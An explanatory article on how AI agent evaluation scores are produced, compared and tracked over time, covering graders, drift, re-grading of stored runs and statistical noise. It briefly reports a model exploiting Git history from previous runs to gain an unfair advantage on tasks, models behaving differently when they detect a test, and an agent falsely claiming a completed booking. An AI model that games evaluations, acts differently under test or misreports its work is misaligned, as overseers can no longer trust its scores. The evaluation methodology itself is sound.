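# Tracking AI evaluation scores over time: from captured runs to comparable numbers, and how comparisons drift

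## What an evaluation pipeline records and what its score depends on

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system an input, records what it does, and grades the record by a rule. Most current evaluations test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the newer ones test agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter, or a booking system, until they complete a job or stop without completing it. AI companies run evaluations before they release a model. Businesses that build on those models run them to check whether an update broke anything, and government institutes run them to assess risks such as help with hacking. People in the field say "eval" for short and call a widely shared evaluation a benchmark.

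An evaluation pipeline is software that does this work automatically and repeatedly. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) defines an eval as a prompt, a captured run, a few checks and a score to compare over time. Most of the problems arise when comparing scores. A score of 76% means little without an earlier score to compare it with, and between the two dates the provider may have updated the model, an engineer may have fixed a bug in the grading code, and the test's maintainers may have dropped its worst questions.

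### One task, from prompt to score

A task is one test item, with its prompt, starting conditions and criteria for success. Suppose an airline wants to test a customer-service agent. The prompt for one task might be a request to move a Thursday flight to Friday morning for a fee of no more than $75. The booking database has to start with a Thursday reservation and a Friday flight with a free seat, and someone has to write down what counts as success. The airline might have 200 tasks, covering refunds and lost bags as well as changed flights, and score them together as a suite. Any edit to the tasks or their checks creates a new suite version.

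A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the source of much of this vocabulary, calls this a "trial". Two layers of software surround the model during a run. The scaffold lets the model act as an agent. It supplies standing instructions and a list of tools, passes the model's requests to the booking system, returns the results and ends the loop. The evaluation harness, which sits outside the scaffold, resets the database, starts the run, stores the record, applies the grading and computes the score. Many writers also call the scaffold a harness, so it helps to check which one they mean.

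The run produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of messages, tool calls, visible reasoning and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, here the contents of the database, plus any files the agent produced. Anthropic uses a booking agent to show how the two can differ. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. A grader given only that message would pass the run.

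A check is a single assertion about the transcript or the outcome that can pass or fail. The flight change might have four:

- the Friday reservation exists;
- the Thursday reservation is gone;
- the fee is $75 or less;
- the final message gives the customer the new departure time.

A grader is whatever applies the checks, whether code, a model or a person. A few lines of code can answer the database questions. The departure time is harder to check because an agent can phrase it in many ways, so the airline might use a judge, which is a language model acting as a grader. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it rejects correct answers in a form its author did not expect. Judges can handle varied wording but may return different verdicts on the same text. Human graders are slow and expensive, but developers usually calibrate judges against their verdicts.

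The harness then has to combine the checks into a score. Suppose the agent changes the flight correctly but forgets to mention the departure time, so it passes three of the four checks. The run scores 0 if a task counts as solved only when every check passes, and 0.75 if the checks carry equal weight. When a task is run several times, the score also depends on how the runs are combined. If p is the probability that the agent solves a task on a single run, the probability of at least one success in k runs, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%. A chart can therefore show the same behavior as 75%, 98% or 42%, depending on the metric.

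### The inputs to a score

Drawing on inventories such as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one can write a score S as a function of seven inputs:

S = f(M, C, E, T, G, A, ε)

| Input | What it covers |
|---|---|
| M, served model | The trained weights, plus the way a provider runs them: numerical precision, length limits, serving software, safety filters |
| C, scaffold | Standing instructions, tools, sampling settings, retries, the rule for stopping |
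| E, machines | Processors, memory, network, time limits, the number of simultaneous runs |
| T, tasks | Prompts, starting conditions, criteria for success, any simulated customer |
| G, graders | Grading code, the judge and its instructions, the people who grade |
| A, aggregation | The rules that turn checks into one number, including the treatment of crashed runs |
| ε, chance | Randomness in the model's output and in the environment |

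Evaluators choose most of these themselves. Epoch AI points out that the big exception is the served model, which usually arrives over the internet from a company that decides how to run it. Two companies can serve the same published weights, but one may round the numbers more coarsely to save money, cut long answers short, or misconfigure the input format the model expects. Some providers offer a snapshot, a model version that they say will not change. This helps, though the promise may not cover the systems that serve the model.

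The machines an evaluation runs on matter more for agents than for models that answer a question in one go, because an agent's run depends on every system it uses. Anthropic engineers list hardware, concurrency and network bandwidth as possible influences. They also have the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day, though they have not formally measured this.

Whether an evaluation tests the scaffold along with the model is partly a choice. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats an agent's score as the joint result of the model and of decisions about context, tools, parsing, retries and stopping. The benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs all models in one plain scaffold written for the purpose. It avoids commercial coding products because they change between releases, and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. An airline choosing a product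 to deploy has reason to test the scaffold too, because it is a large part of what the airline is buying. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls what is being tested the object of measurement and makes choosing it the first step of any evaluation. Anything outside the object becomes a condition of measurement, called a facet.

Their framework also explains why a leaderboard can survive a change that ruins a trend line. If a stricter judge takes four points off every model, the ranking on that day stays as it was, because the shared effect cancels. The absolute scores do not survive it, and a chart of one model over time will show a four-point drop. (If the judge is stricter with some models than with others, the ranking goes too.)

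A baseline is an earlier score or system used as the point of comparison. Call the baseline score S₁ and the new score S₂. The difference S₂ − S₁ shows a change in the model only if the scaffold, machines, tasks, graders and aggregation rule stayed fixed between the two dates, or if someone knows how much each change contributed. The difference must also be larger than chance would produce. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says that grading should always be the same across a comparison. Prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find the best each can do. The guidance also tells evaluators to store full logs along with the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings, because without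 these nobody can later work out which inputs changed.

### How a comparison fails

Drift is a change in scores over time that comes from something other than the property under test. One source is a measured system that changes without notice. For example, a dashboard shows the same model name in March and June, but the provider has replaced the system behind it. The June score may accurately measure what customers received in June, but the label is wrong, and anyone who reads the chart as the history of one model will draw a false conclusion.

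The instrument can also change. It includes everything that turns the model's behaviour into a score: tasks, graders, machines, aggregation, and the code that joins them. Hanover College's *Within subjects*, a teaching page on experimental design, gives the example of a spring scale that stretches over a day of weighing, so the same sacks of flour read heavier by evening. It also gives the example of human judges, who may start to pay more attention to a diver's feet. The metrology term for the scale's change is JCGM's *instrumental drift*, which covers only continuous or incremental change that arises in the instrument itself. Evaluation pipelines more often change abruptly, when someone merges new code.

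These jumps are easy to miss. A leaderboard collects results over months, and Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, observes that scores from different versions of the grading code then appear in one column as if they had been measured the same way. Faulty scores also look like valid ones. In some pipelines, grading starts only when a conversation formally ends, so if an agent signs off in an unexpected way, its work is never graded and the pipeline stores the same zero it would store for a failure.

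An anchor set, a fixed collection of items with fixed reference grades, can show that a grader has changed. For example, it might contain 100 saved transcripts on which two experts agreed. If the judge passed 60 of them in March and passes 55 in June, it has become stricter, and evaluators can detect this without running an agent. They can also regrade all the old transcripts with the new graders to get a fresh baseline. Liu cautions that this is a new measurement with its own possible errors, because the new code has to interpret the old files correctly.

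The remaining failure is a loss of validity while the suite itself stays unchanged. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is meant to measure. Contamination reduces it when the tasks or their solutions enter the training data and the score comes to reflect memory. Saturation reduces it when models score so close to the maximum that the suite can no longer tell them apart. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor that is sensitive only within a certain range of ability. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested, in which case the score describes its behaviour under test and may not describe its behaviour with customers.

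A new suite version can restore lost validity, but it also changes the measuring instrument. School testing has faced this problem for decades. *Setting New Standards* (National Academies, 2017) takes a maxim by Beaton as the guiding rule of the main US national test of school pupils: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Yet the subjects that schools teach keep changing, and Ho (2022) argues in *Measuring Change in a Changing World* that a test that never changes gradually stops measuring what pupils are learning now. The US programme responded by running two assessments, one that adapts and one that stays the same. Ho prefers to replace questions a few at a time, much as statisticians who track consumer prices replaced the rotary phone with the mobile, and to require only that scores be comparable within a window of four to eight years.

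Linking means placing scores from different suite versions on one scale, and it relies on tasks or models that both versions share. If an agent scores 71% on the old suite and 64% on the new one in the same week, the seven-point drop comes from the change of suite. Adding seven to every later score may not correct for that change, because another agent might lose only two points in the switch. Ho warns against drawing charts as if a simple shift could join two trends across a break.

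### A fall from 82% to 76%

Return to the airline, and suppose that its dashboard read 82% in March and reads 76% in June, with 200 tasks and one run per task. In passes, that is 164 and then 152. Someone in the Monday meeting will say the model got worse. Perhaps it did, but the reading is also compatible with each of these:

- The provider kept the weights and changed the serving, and long answers now break off before the agent confirms the booking.
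- A scaffold update makes the agent ask for confirmation once more, and the simulated customer never replies.
- The test database runs on a slower machine, which pushes some runs past the time limit.
- The maintainers added 16 hard tasks and the agent fails them all. It still solves the original 164, and 164 out of 216 is 76%.
- A new judge wants the departure time with its time zone.
- Twelve runs that would have passed crashed, and the harness stored them as failures.
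- The March model had seen some of the tasks in training and its successor had not, so that 82% was the misleading figure.
- Nothing changed, and the agent was unlucky.

Several of these can be true at once, and their effects can cancel out. If the dashboard had still read 82% in June, performance could have fallen six points while the judge became six points more lenient.

The airline can estimate how much its score varies by chance. If pᵢ is the probability that the agent passes task i, and the runs are independent, then the difference between two scores from an unchanged system has a standard deviation of √(2 Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n, where n is the number of tasks. The noise is greatest if the agent has the same chance, around 80%, of passing every task. The standard deviation is then about 4 points, and about one comparison in seven will show a swing of six points or more in either direction.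 Real agents tend to be more consistent than that. If 144 tasks always pass, 16 always fail and 40 pass half the time, the standard deviation drops to 2.2 points, and a swing that large occurs in about one comparison in a hundred. The airline can measure its own noise by running the suite several times in one day, though runs that share an overloaded machine tend to fail together, and the formula then understates the noise.

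If chance seems unlikely to explain the difference and the March model is still available as a snapshot, the most informative next step is to run it through the June pipeline. A score near 82% suggests that the change of model caused the difference, while a score near 76% suggests that the pipeline did or that the snapshot changed. If the provider has retired the March model, the airline can still apply the June graders to the March transcripts, but this tests only the grading and aggregation, not the scaffold or the machines.

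## One agent skill tested from prompt to tracked score

Kundel and Chua use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their example. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can load when a request calls for them. Their skill, setup-demo-app, contains instructions for making a small web app. The steps are to create the project with the tool Vite, download its libraries with npm (the usual package manager for JavaScript), configure the styling library Tailwind, and write a header and a card. Codex decides whether to load a skill mainly from its name and short description, so rewording the description can change the score even if the instructions stay the same.

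They advise deciding what success means before writing the skill, and they sort the criteria into four kinds of goal:

- outcome: the app runs, and package.json, the file that lists its libraries, exists;
- process: Codex loaded the skill and ran the commands it prescribes;
- style: the code follows the requested conventions, such as Tailwind for all styling;
- efficiency: Codex ran no pointless commands and used no more text than it needed.

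### The prompts and the saved log

For a single skill, Kundel and Chua think 10 to 20 prompts are enough. Agent Skills, a website that documents the skill format, suggests starting with two or three, while Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Small suites work early on because early edits tend to have large effects. But in a suite of ten, each prompt is worth ten percentage points, and its result can easily flip by chance.

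The sample file has four prompts. One names the skill. Another describes the job (a minimal React demo app with Tailwind) and leaves Codex to find the skill. A third includes the same job in a request about an OpenAI product. The last is a negative control that asks Codex to add Tailwind to an existing app. The skill should not trigger there, because the user does not want a new project.

Anthropic's team had the same problem with web search in its Claude app. If every test query needs a search, an agent that searches for everything will score well, so the team added queries that the model should answer from memory. One negative control gives little protection, because in a suite of 20 prompts with one control, a skill that triggers on every request would still get 95% of the triggering decisions right. It is better to have several controls and report their pass rate separately.

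For each prompt, a short script runs Codex without a human present and saves its event log. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, the log has one event per line, covering the start and end of each turn, errors, and items such as messages, commands, file changes and web searches. The page doesn't list skill loading as an item type, so a harness may have to infer it, for example from a command that reads the skill's file.

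### How the code checks mislead

The script applies two checks. One searches the log for a command that contains the text "npm install", and the other looks for package.json in a folder called demo-app. They take almost no time, and when one fails, an engineer can open the log and see why. Both can produce false passes and false failures.

The text search counts a command as soon as it starts, whatever the result, so it passes when the download fails halfway. It also passes on `npm install --dry-run`, which, according to npm, only reports what an installation would do. It would pass if Codex searched a manual for the words "npm install". It fails on `npm i` and `npm add`, which are aliases for the same command, and on `npm ci`, which installs the exact versions in the project's lock file. If a Codex update switched from `npm install` to `npm i`, this check would drop from 100% to 0% even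 though the apps stayed identical.

A stricter check could accept any install command and require that it succeeded. The log appears to contain enough information for this. In docs.rs' *codex-codes 0.101.1*, a third-party library for reading Codex output, each command event has a status (in progress, completed, failed or declined) and, once the command ends, an exit code.

That is still a test of one step, and Anthropic warns against requiring a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody expected. But Kundel and Chua have a good reason to check the steps, because if Codex builds a good app without loading the skill, the app is no evidence about the skill. I expect most teams would do best by scoring the outcome and keeping the process checks as diagnostics.

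To check the outcome, Kundel and Chua suggest later adding a test to the suite that builds the finished app. This catches missing libraries however the agent tried to install them.

The file check looks for package.json in demo-app, but the first prompt in the sample file asks for an app named devday-demo. The script uses a different prompt and avoids this mismatch, but anyone who runs the whole file through the check will record a failure whenever Codex follows that first prompt's instruction. The check can also pass wrongly if an earlier run left a demo-app folder behind, because package.json then exists before Codex has done anything. Each run therefore needs a clean directory. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the Git history of previous runs.

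Codex does not start outside a Git repository unless a flag disables that rule, and the sample script discards the exit code that would show this failure. The log is then empty and both checks fail, just as they would if Codex had run and built nothing. On a negative control, where the skill should not trigger, the same crash looks like a success. A harness should confirm that the run finished before it applies any other check, and count crashes separately.

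### A judge with a fixed form to fill in

Code can't easily test whether the components follow the requested conventions, so Kundel and Chua run Codex again on the finished project, with a prompt that lists four requirements. Codex runs in a read-only sandbox by default, so it can't change the project while grading it. A schema restricts the reply to an overall pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100, and an identifier, verdict and note for each check.

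The fixed fields let a program compare replies easily, but the standard behind the verdicts can still vary because the prompt does not define what earns 85 rather than 70. The schema would also accept a reply that passes the project overall but fails one of its checks, or a reply that omits a check. Taking only the four verdicts from the judge and computing the total in code is safer. The command also does not name a model, so a new default model in Codex could change the builder and the judge on the same day.

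Agent Skills recommends that a judge quote evidence for every pass. For example, if a check requires a summary and the output has only one vague sentence under the heading "Summary", the check should fail. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" and using a separate judge for each quality.

| Grader | Best use for this skill | Common error | What may change between two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
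| Code | Build result, files, exit codes | Rejects a valid alternative | The checks, or the format of the log |
| Model | Code conventions, component structure | Gives inconsistent or lenient verdicts | The judge model or its prompt |
| Human | Whether the app suits its purpose | Tires, or disagrees with a colleague | The people and their standards |

Human reviewers also notice faults that nobody wrote a check for, including faults in the graders. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading code rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some tasks were also ambiguous, and some could not be reproduced exactly. The score was 95% after the fixes and with a less restrictive scaffold, so the two scores don't show how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes and how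 much from the scaffold.

### One set of results, two directions

Suppose a team tests an old and a new version of the skill on ten prompts, nine that ask for an app and one negative control. The team checks whether each app builds, which counts for 40% of its score, and whether it configures Tailwind, uses TypeScript and puts components in the right folder, which count for 20% each. The old version produces seven perfect apps and nothing for the other two app prompts. The new version produces nine apps that build, but four of them have their components in the wrong folder. Both versions pass the control.

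| Scoring rule | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 8/10 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Average weighted score | 8/10 = 80% | (5 + 4 × 0.8 + 1)/10 = 92% |
| Weighted score of at least 0.75 counts as a pass | 8/10 = 80% | 10/10 = 100% |

So the new version is 20 points worse, 12 points better or 20 points better, depending on the scoring rule. The fair figure is 60% if other software needs the components to be in that folder, because four of the apps are then useless. If a developer will delete the demo the same day, 92% is closer. The team should choose the rule before it sees the results and use the same rule for every score on a chart.

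Kundel and Chua favor a short list of checks that must all pass, whereas Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Weighted scoring distinguishes a run that nearly succeeded from one that produced nothing, but it also gives 0.6 to an app that meets every requirement except building. A hybrid rule can require a successful build and weight the other checks.

Under an all-must-pass rule, adding checks can lower the pass rate even when the skill hasn't changed. If each check passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, a run passes all of four checks 81% of the time and all of eight checks 66% of the time, a drop of 15 points. Under weighted scoring, adding easy checks raises the average. Agent Skills advises removing any check that passes both with and without the skill, because it inflates the pass rate and doesn't measure the skill's value. Such a check may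 still be worth keeping elsewhere, since a future model update could break the behavior it tests.

Agent Skills also recommends running each prompt twice, once with the skill and once either without it or with a saved copy of the previous version. If both runs happen on the same day with the same model, machine and judge, the main differences between them are the skill and chance.

### Suites that grow and tasks that graduate

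Anthropic separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent struggles with, so its pass rate starts low. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its score should stay near 100% and a drop signals a fault. If a capability task fails every time over many runs, the most likely cause is a flaw in the task. Anthropic suggests writing a reference solution for each task to prove that it is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer.

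Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move the task to the regression suite, but this also changes the capability score. If the agent passes 12 of 20 tasks (60%) and the team moves five that it always passes, the score becomes 7 out of 15 (47%), even though the agent hasn't changed.

The same thing happens when a team follows Kundel and Chua's advice to turn real failures into tests. The advice is sound, because those failures show what the original prompts missed. But the new prompts enter the suite precisely because the skill failed them. Suppose the skill passes 18 of 20 prompts, and users then find five requests that it gets wrong. The team adds all five and fixes three:

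| Version of the skill | Original 20 prompts | Expanded suite of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | 18 (90%) | 18 (72%) |
| After the fixes | 18 (90%) | 21 (84%) |

On a dashboard that shows only the latest suite, the score would fall from 90% to 84%, although the skill improved with no regressions. Comparing scores within either column is fair. The team can keep reporting scores on the original 20 prompts, or run the old skill on the expanded suite and start a new line at 72%. Running the old skill several times is worthwhile because some of the five failures may have been due to chance. A prompt that fails one time in three will pass most reruns without any fix.

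### What to store

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, writes a log for every evaluation. The right-hand column below uses fields from *inspect_ai.log*.

| Input | What to store for this skill | Related fields in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, settings | Model, address, generation settings, fallbacks to another model |
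| Scaffold | Codex version and settings, text of the skill | Solver and its arguments, package versions, limits |
| Environment | Node and npm versions, lock file | Sandbox type and configuration file |
| Tasks | Prompts and suite version | Task version, dataset location, task identifiers |
| Graders | Code version, judge model, prompt, schema | Scorers and their arguments, Git commit |
| Chance | Seeds where the provider accepts them, number of runs | Generation settings, number of repeats |
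| Evidence | Event log and finished project | Messages, events, scores, errors |

The environment is easy to neglect, but it can change between runs because the skill's instructions call for the latest version of Vite and for Tailwind with no version number. By default, npm installs the release tagged "latest" unless it is incompatible with the installed version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. A run in June can therefore use different library versions from a run in March, and two machines with different Node versions can differ on the same day. Each app's lock file records the versions it received.

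Inspect also records whether the code had uncommitted changes, which a Git commit alone would not show, and how many runs each scorer left ungraded. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, unless the user asks for all of them. The documented record of a run lists the files copied into the sandbox at the start but has no field for the whole project as the agent left it, so users have to save that themselves.

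*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that keeps a fuller record. It logs both shell commands and the agent's event stream, because file reads and edits made through built-in tools don't appear in the shell log. It also fingerprints the files before and after each run and saves a full copy of the final directory, so that evaluators can apply new checks without running the agent again.

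*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a common format for sharing results between frameworks, with converters for Inspect and two other widely used frameworks. Each record covers the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and the meaning of each metric, including whether higher is better. An optional companion file holds the individual prompts, outputs and tool calls. The format marks missing settings as missing instead of filling in a default, which matters because most published results lack them. For example, the platform that served the model is absent or unknown in 98% of the rows in the paper's database.

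Individual records can show why two totals differ. When Batzner and colleagues reran benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford framework, one comparison failed because a change in row order had selected different test examples. In another, the official outputs were empty and had scored zero, while the local ones contained text. But a common format does not recover details that nobody saved, and the team could not always find the cause of a mismatch.

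### Grading stored runs again

Suppose the search for "npm install" passed 18 of 20 runs in March. In June, the team switches to a check that requires a successful exit code and accepts aliases, and 17 of 20 runs pass. The chart shows a fall from 90% to 85%. The team then applies the June check to the March logs and finds that three of the March passes were failed installations and one failure was a successful `npm i`. The March score becomes 16 out of 20, and the chart now shows a rise from 80% to 85%. The team did not have to run the March agent again. If the new check had required a working build, the team would also have needed the saved projects and their libraries.

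*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reaches every verdict by applying fixed rules to the final databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages, so the same record always gets the same grade. A model judge may grade the same record differently each time, but it can still grade stored runs. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to apply a new scorer to an old Inspect log, or several judge models to one log. By default, Inspect writes a new file with the new scores beside the old ones. If someone corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the earlier value and can record who changed it and why.

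Rerunning the old command does not always reproduce the old measurement, because the task file, scorers or model may have changed since March. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command runs the task file and scorers named in the log and uses the model recorded there unless the user overrides it.

Liu found several such problems in public leaderboards. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, a new release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. Re-grading 800 stored runs with the new criteria flipped 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and changed the models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. In the telecom tasks, the re-grading code failed to recognize the agent's name in four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still finished and printed a number.

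The stored transcript can be wrong as well. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 airline records on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mixed the grader's actions with the agent's, because the grader had replayed the correct solution in the environment that kept the list of actions. In 58 of those records, the agent had called no tools but the record showed the complete correct sequence, so a check that searched for the right call would pass the agent anyway. Liu proposes labeling every action with its source, and publishing the changed verdicts task by task whenever someone re-grades a leaderboard.

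It also helps to run the old graders on the stored files before applying new ones. If their scores differ from the original ones by more than a judge's usual variation, the files, the code or the environment has changed, and that change would affect the new graders' scores too.

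## How far a score moves when the model has not changed

A saved transcript records only one of the ways an agent might have handled a task. If the agent tries the whole suite again with the same model, scaffold, machines and graders, some tasks that passed will fail and some that failed will pass, and the total score will usually change too.

### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured these swings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects, a few of them faulty. Automated tests check whether the agent's code change works. They ran three models at two temperatures in each of two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. At temperature 0 it should always pick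 the most likely one. They ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

The table gives the mean of the ten scores and their standard deviation.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
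| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% at temperature 0.6. A team that ran it once before editing a prompt and once after could have recorded a five-point gain from an edit that did nothing. (The choice of scaffold mattered far more for Devstral-2, which lost almost 29 points in R2E-Gym.)

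Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server batches requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the code, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

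Lowering the temperature can also change what the score measures. At a lower temperature, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score, partly because of such shifts.

SWE-bench grades with code, but on benchmarks that use a judge, the judge can add noise too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, reports standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points for two models when the agents reran the tasks from scratch, and of 0.8 and 0.95 points when a judge regraded the same transcripts. Each figure comes from only three repeats, but the judge's noise doesn't look negligible.

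### Reliability on each task

Repeats also give a direct estimate of pass@k and pass^k. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, these come to 99% and 29%. The suite's figure for each is the average over its tasks.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. So the tasks must vary greatly in difficulty for this agent, which nearly always solves some and almost never solves many others.

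A total score can stay steady while the set of solved tasks changes from run to run. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early agent based on GPT-4 scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on six repeats of a smaller SWE-bench suite, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

### The error bar on one score

If a system passes a fraction p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

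For the airline agent that passed 76% of 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 70% to 82%.

This formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, such as all the requests that customers might make. It covers chance both in which tasks ended up in the suite and in what the agent did on them. Repeating the runs reduces only the variation in what the agent did. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the formula gives 2.1 points, while the standard deviation between repeats was 1.5. Variance is the square of these figures, so about half of it came from the runs, and unlimited repeats would still leave an error of about 1.5 points.

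Repeated runs help less on other suites. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, the five runs either all passed or all failed for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The models wrote each answer in one go at a low temperature, so the result may not apply to agents.

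Zhou and colleagues also warn against counting 99 problems run five times each as 495 independent results. Doing so produced an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

Related tasks cause a similar error. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Miller treats each problem as a cluster and adds the products of the deviations within it:

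SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. This correction raises the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the standard error triples. An airline suite with ten versions of the same refund request needs this correction too.

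### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When both systems attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise than a comparison of two totals. Tasks that both pass or both fail drop out, and with them much of the variation in difficulty. Suppose an old and a new agent each attempt 500 tasks once:

| | New agent passes | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent passes | 340 | 40 |
| Old agent fails | 55 | 65 |

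The score rises from 76% to 79%. Give each task a difference of +1, 0 or −1. The mean difference is 15/500, or 3 points, and its standard error is

√[(95/500 − (15/500)²) / 500] = 1.94 points

The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +6.8 points, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given a standard error of 2.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models and finds that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single score. This rule of thumb can be used when only the totals are available, and here it gives 1.91 points.

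An unchanged agent also flips many tasks between runs, so 95 changed tasks do not by themselves show that the agents differ. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeats is 7.5 tasks out of 500. If the tasks vary independently, the expected number of flips between two repeats is twice the square of 7.5, or about 112. The evidence for a change is the imbalance between the 55 flips in one direction and the 40 in the other. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

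This doesn't show that the new agent is no better. If the true gain were 3 points, a comparison of this size would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about one time in three. To detect a true difference Δ four times out of five, each system needs about

K = 2 × (2.8σ / Δ)²

repeats, where σ is the standard deviation between repeats. With σ = 1.5 points, that means four repeats for a 3-point difference, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. The last would take 36,000 agent runs across the two systems. The formula covers differences on these 500 tasks and leaves out the uncertainty about other tasks.

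Repeated runs often help more in paired comparisons than for a single score, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between tasks. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing and by 8 with pairing. With pairing and enough repeats, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Published margins are often too small to detect with a few repeated runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins in nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically. The median was 3.4 points, and confirming a gap of that size on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would take 23 independent runs of each method. A gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile, would take 181.

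### What twenty prompts can detect

The normal approximation behind these intervals is unreliable for a suite of 20 prompts, so counting flips is better. If a change made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that five flips all go in the same direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. For six flips it is 3%. If a new version of a skill loses no prompts, it must therefore gain six, a rise of 30 points, to reach the 5% threshold. If it loses one, it must gain eight.

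If a skill already passes 16 of 20 prompts, no improvement can reach the threshold, because even a perfect score adds only four passes. A team could halve the skill's error rate and be unable to tell from one run of the suite.

Running each prompt several times helps, but a small suite can still reliably detect only large differences. Miller gives an example in which prompts vary widely in difficulty and two models partly agree on which are hard. Under the same assumptions, a 20-prompt suite would have an 80% chance of detecting a 42-point difference with one run per prompt, or a 24-point difference with ten. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, which may happen to suit one version. Even so, a failure on a prompt that has always passed is a good reason to read the transcript.

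### How a memory limit changes the score

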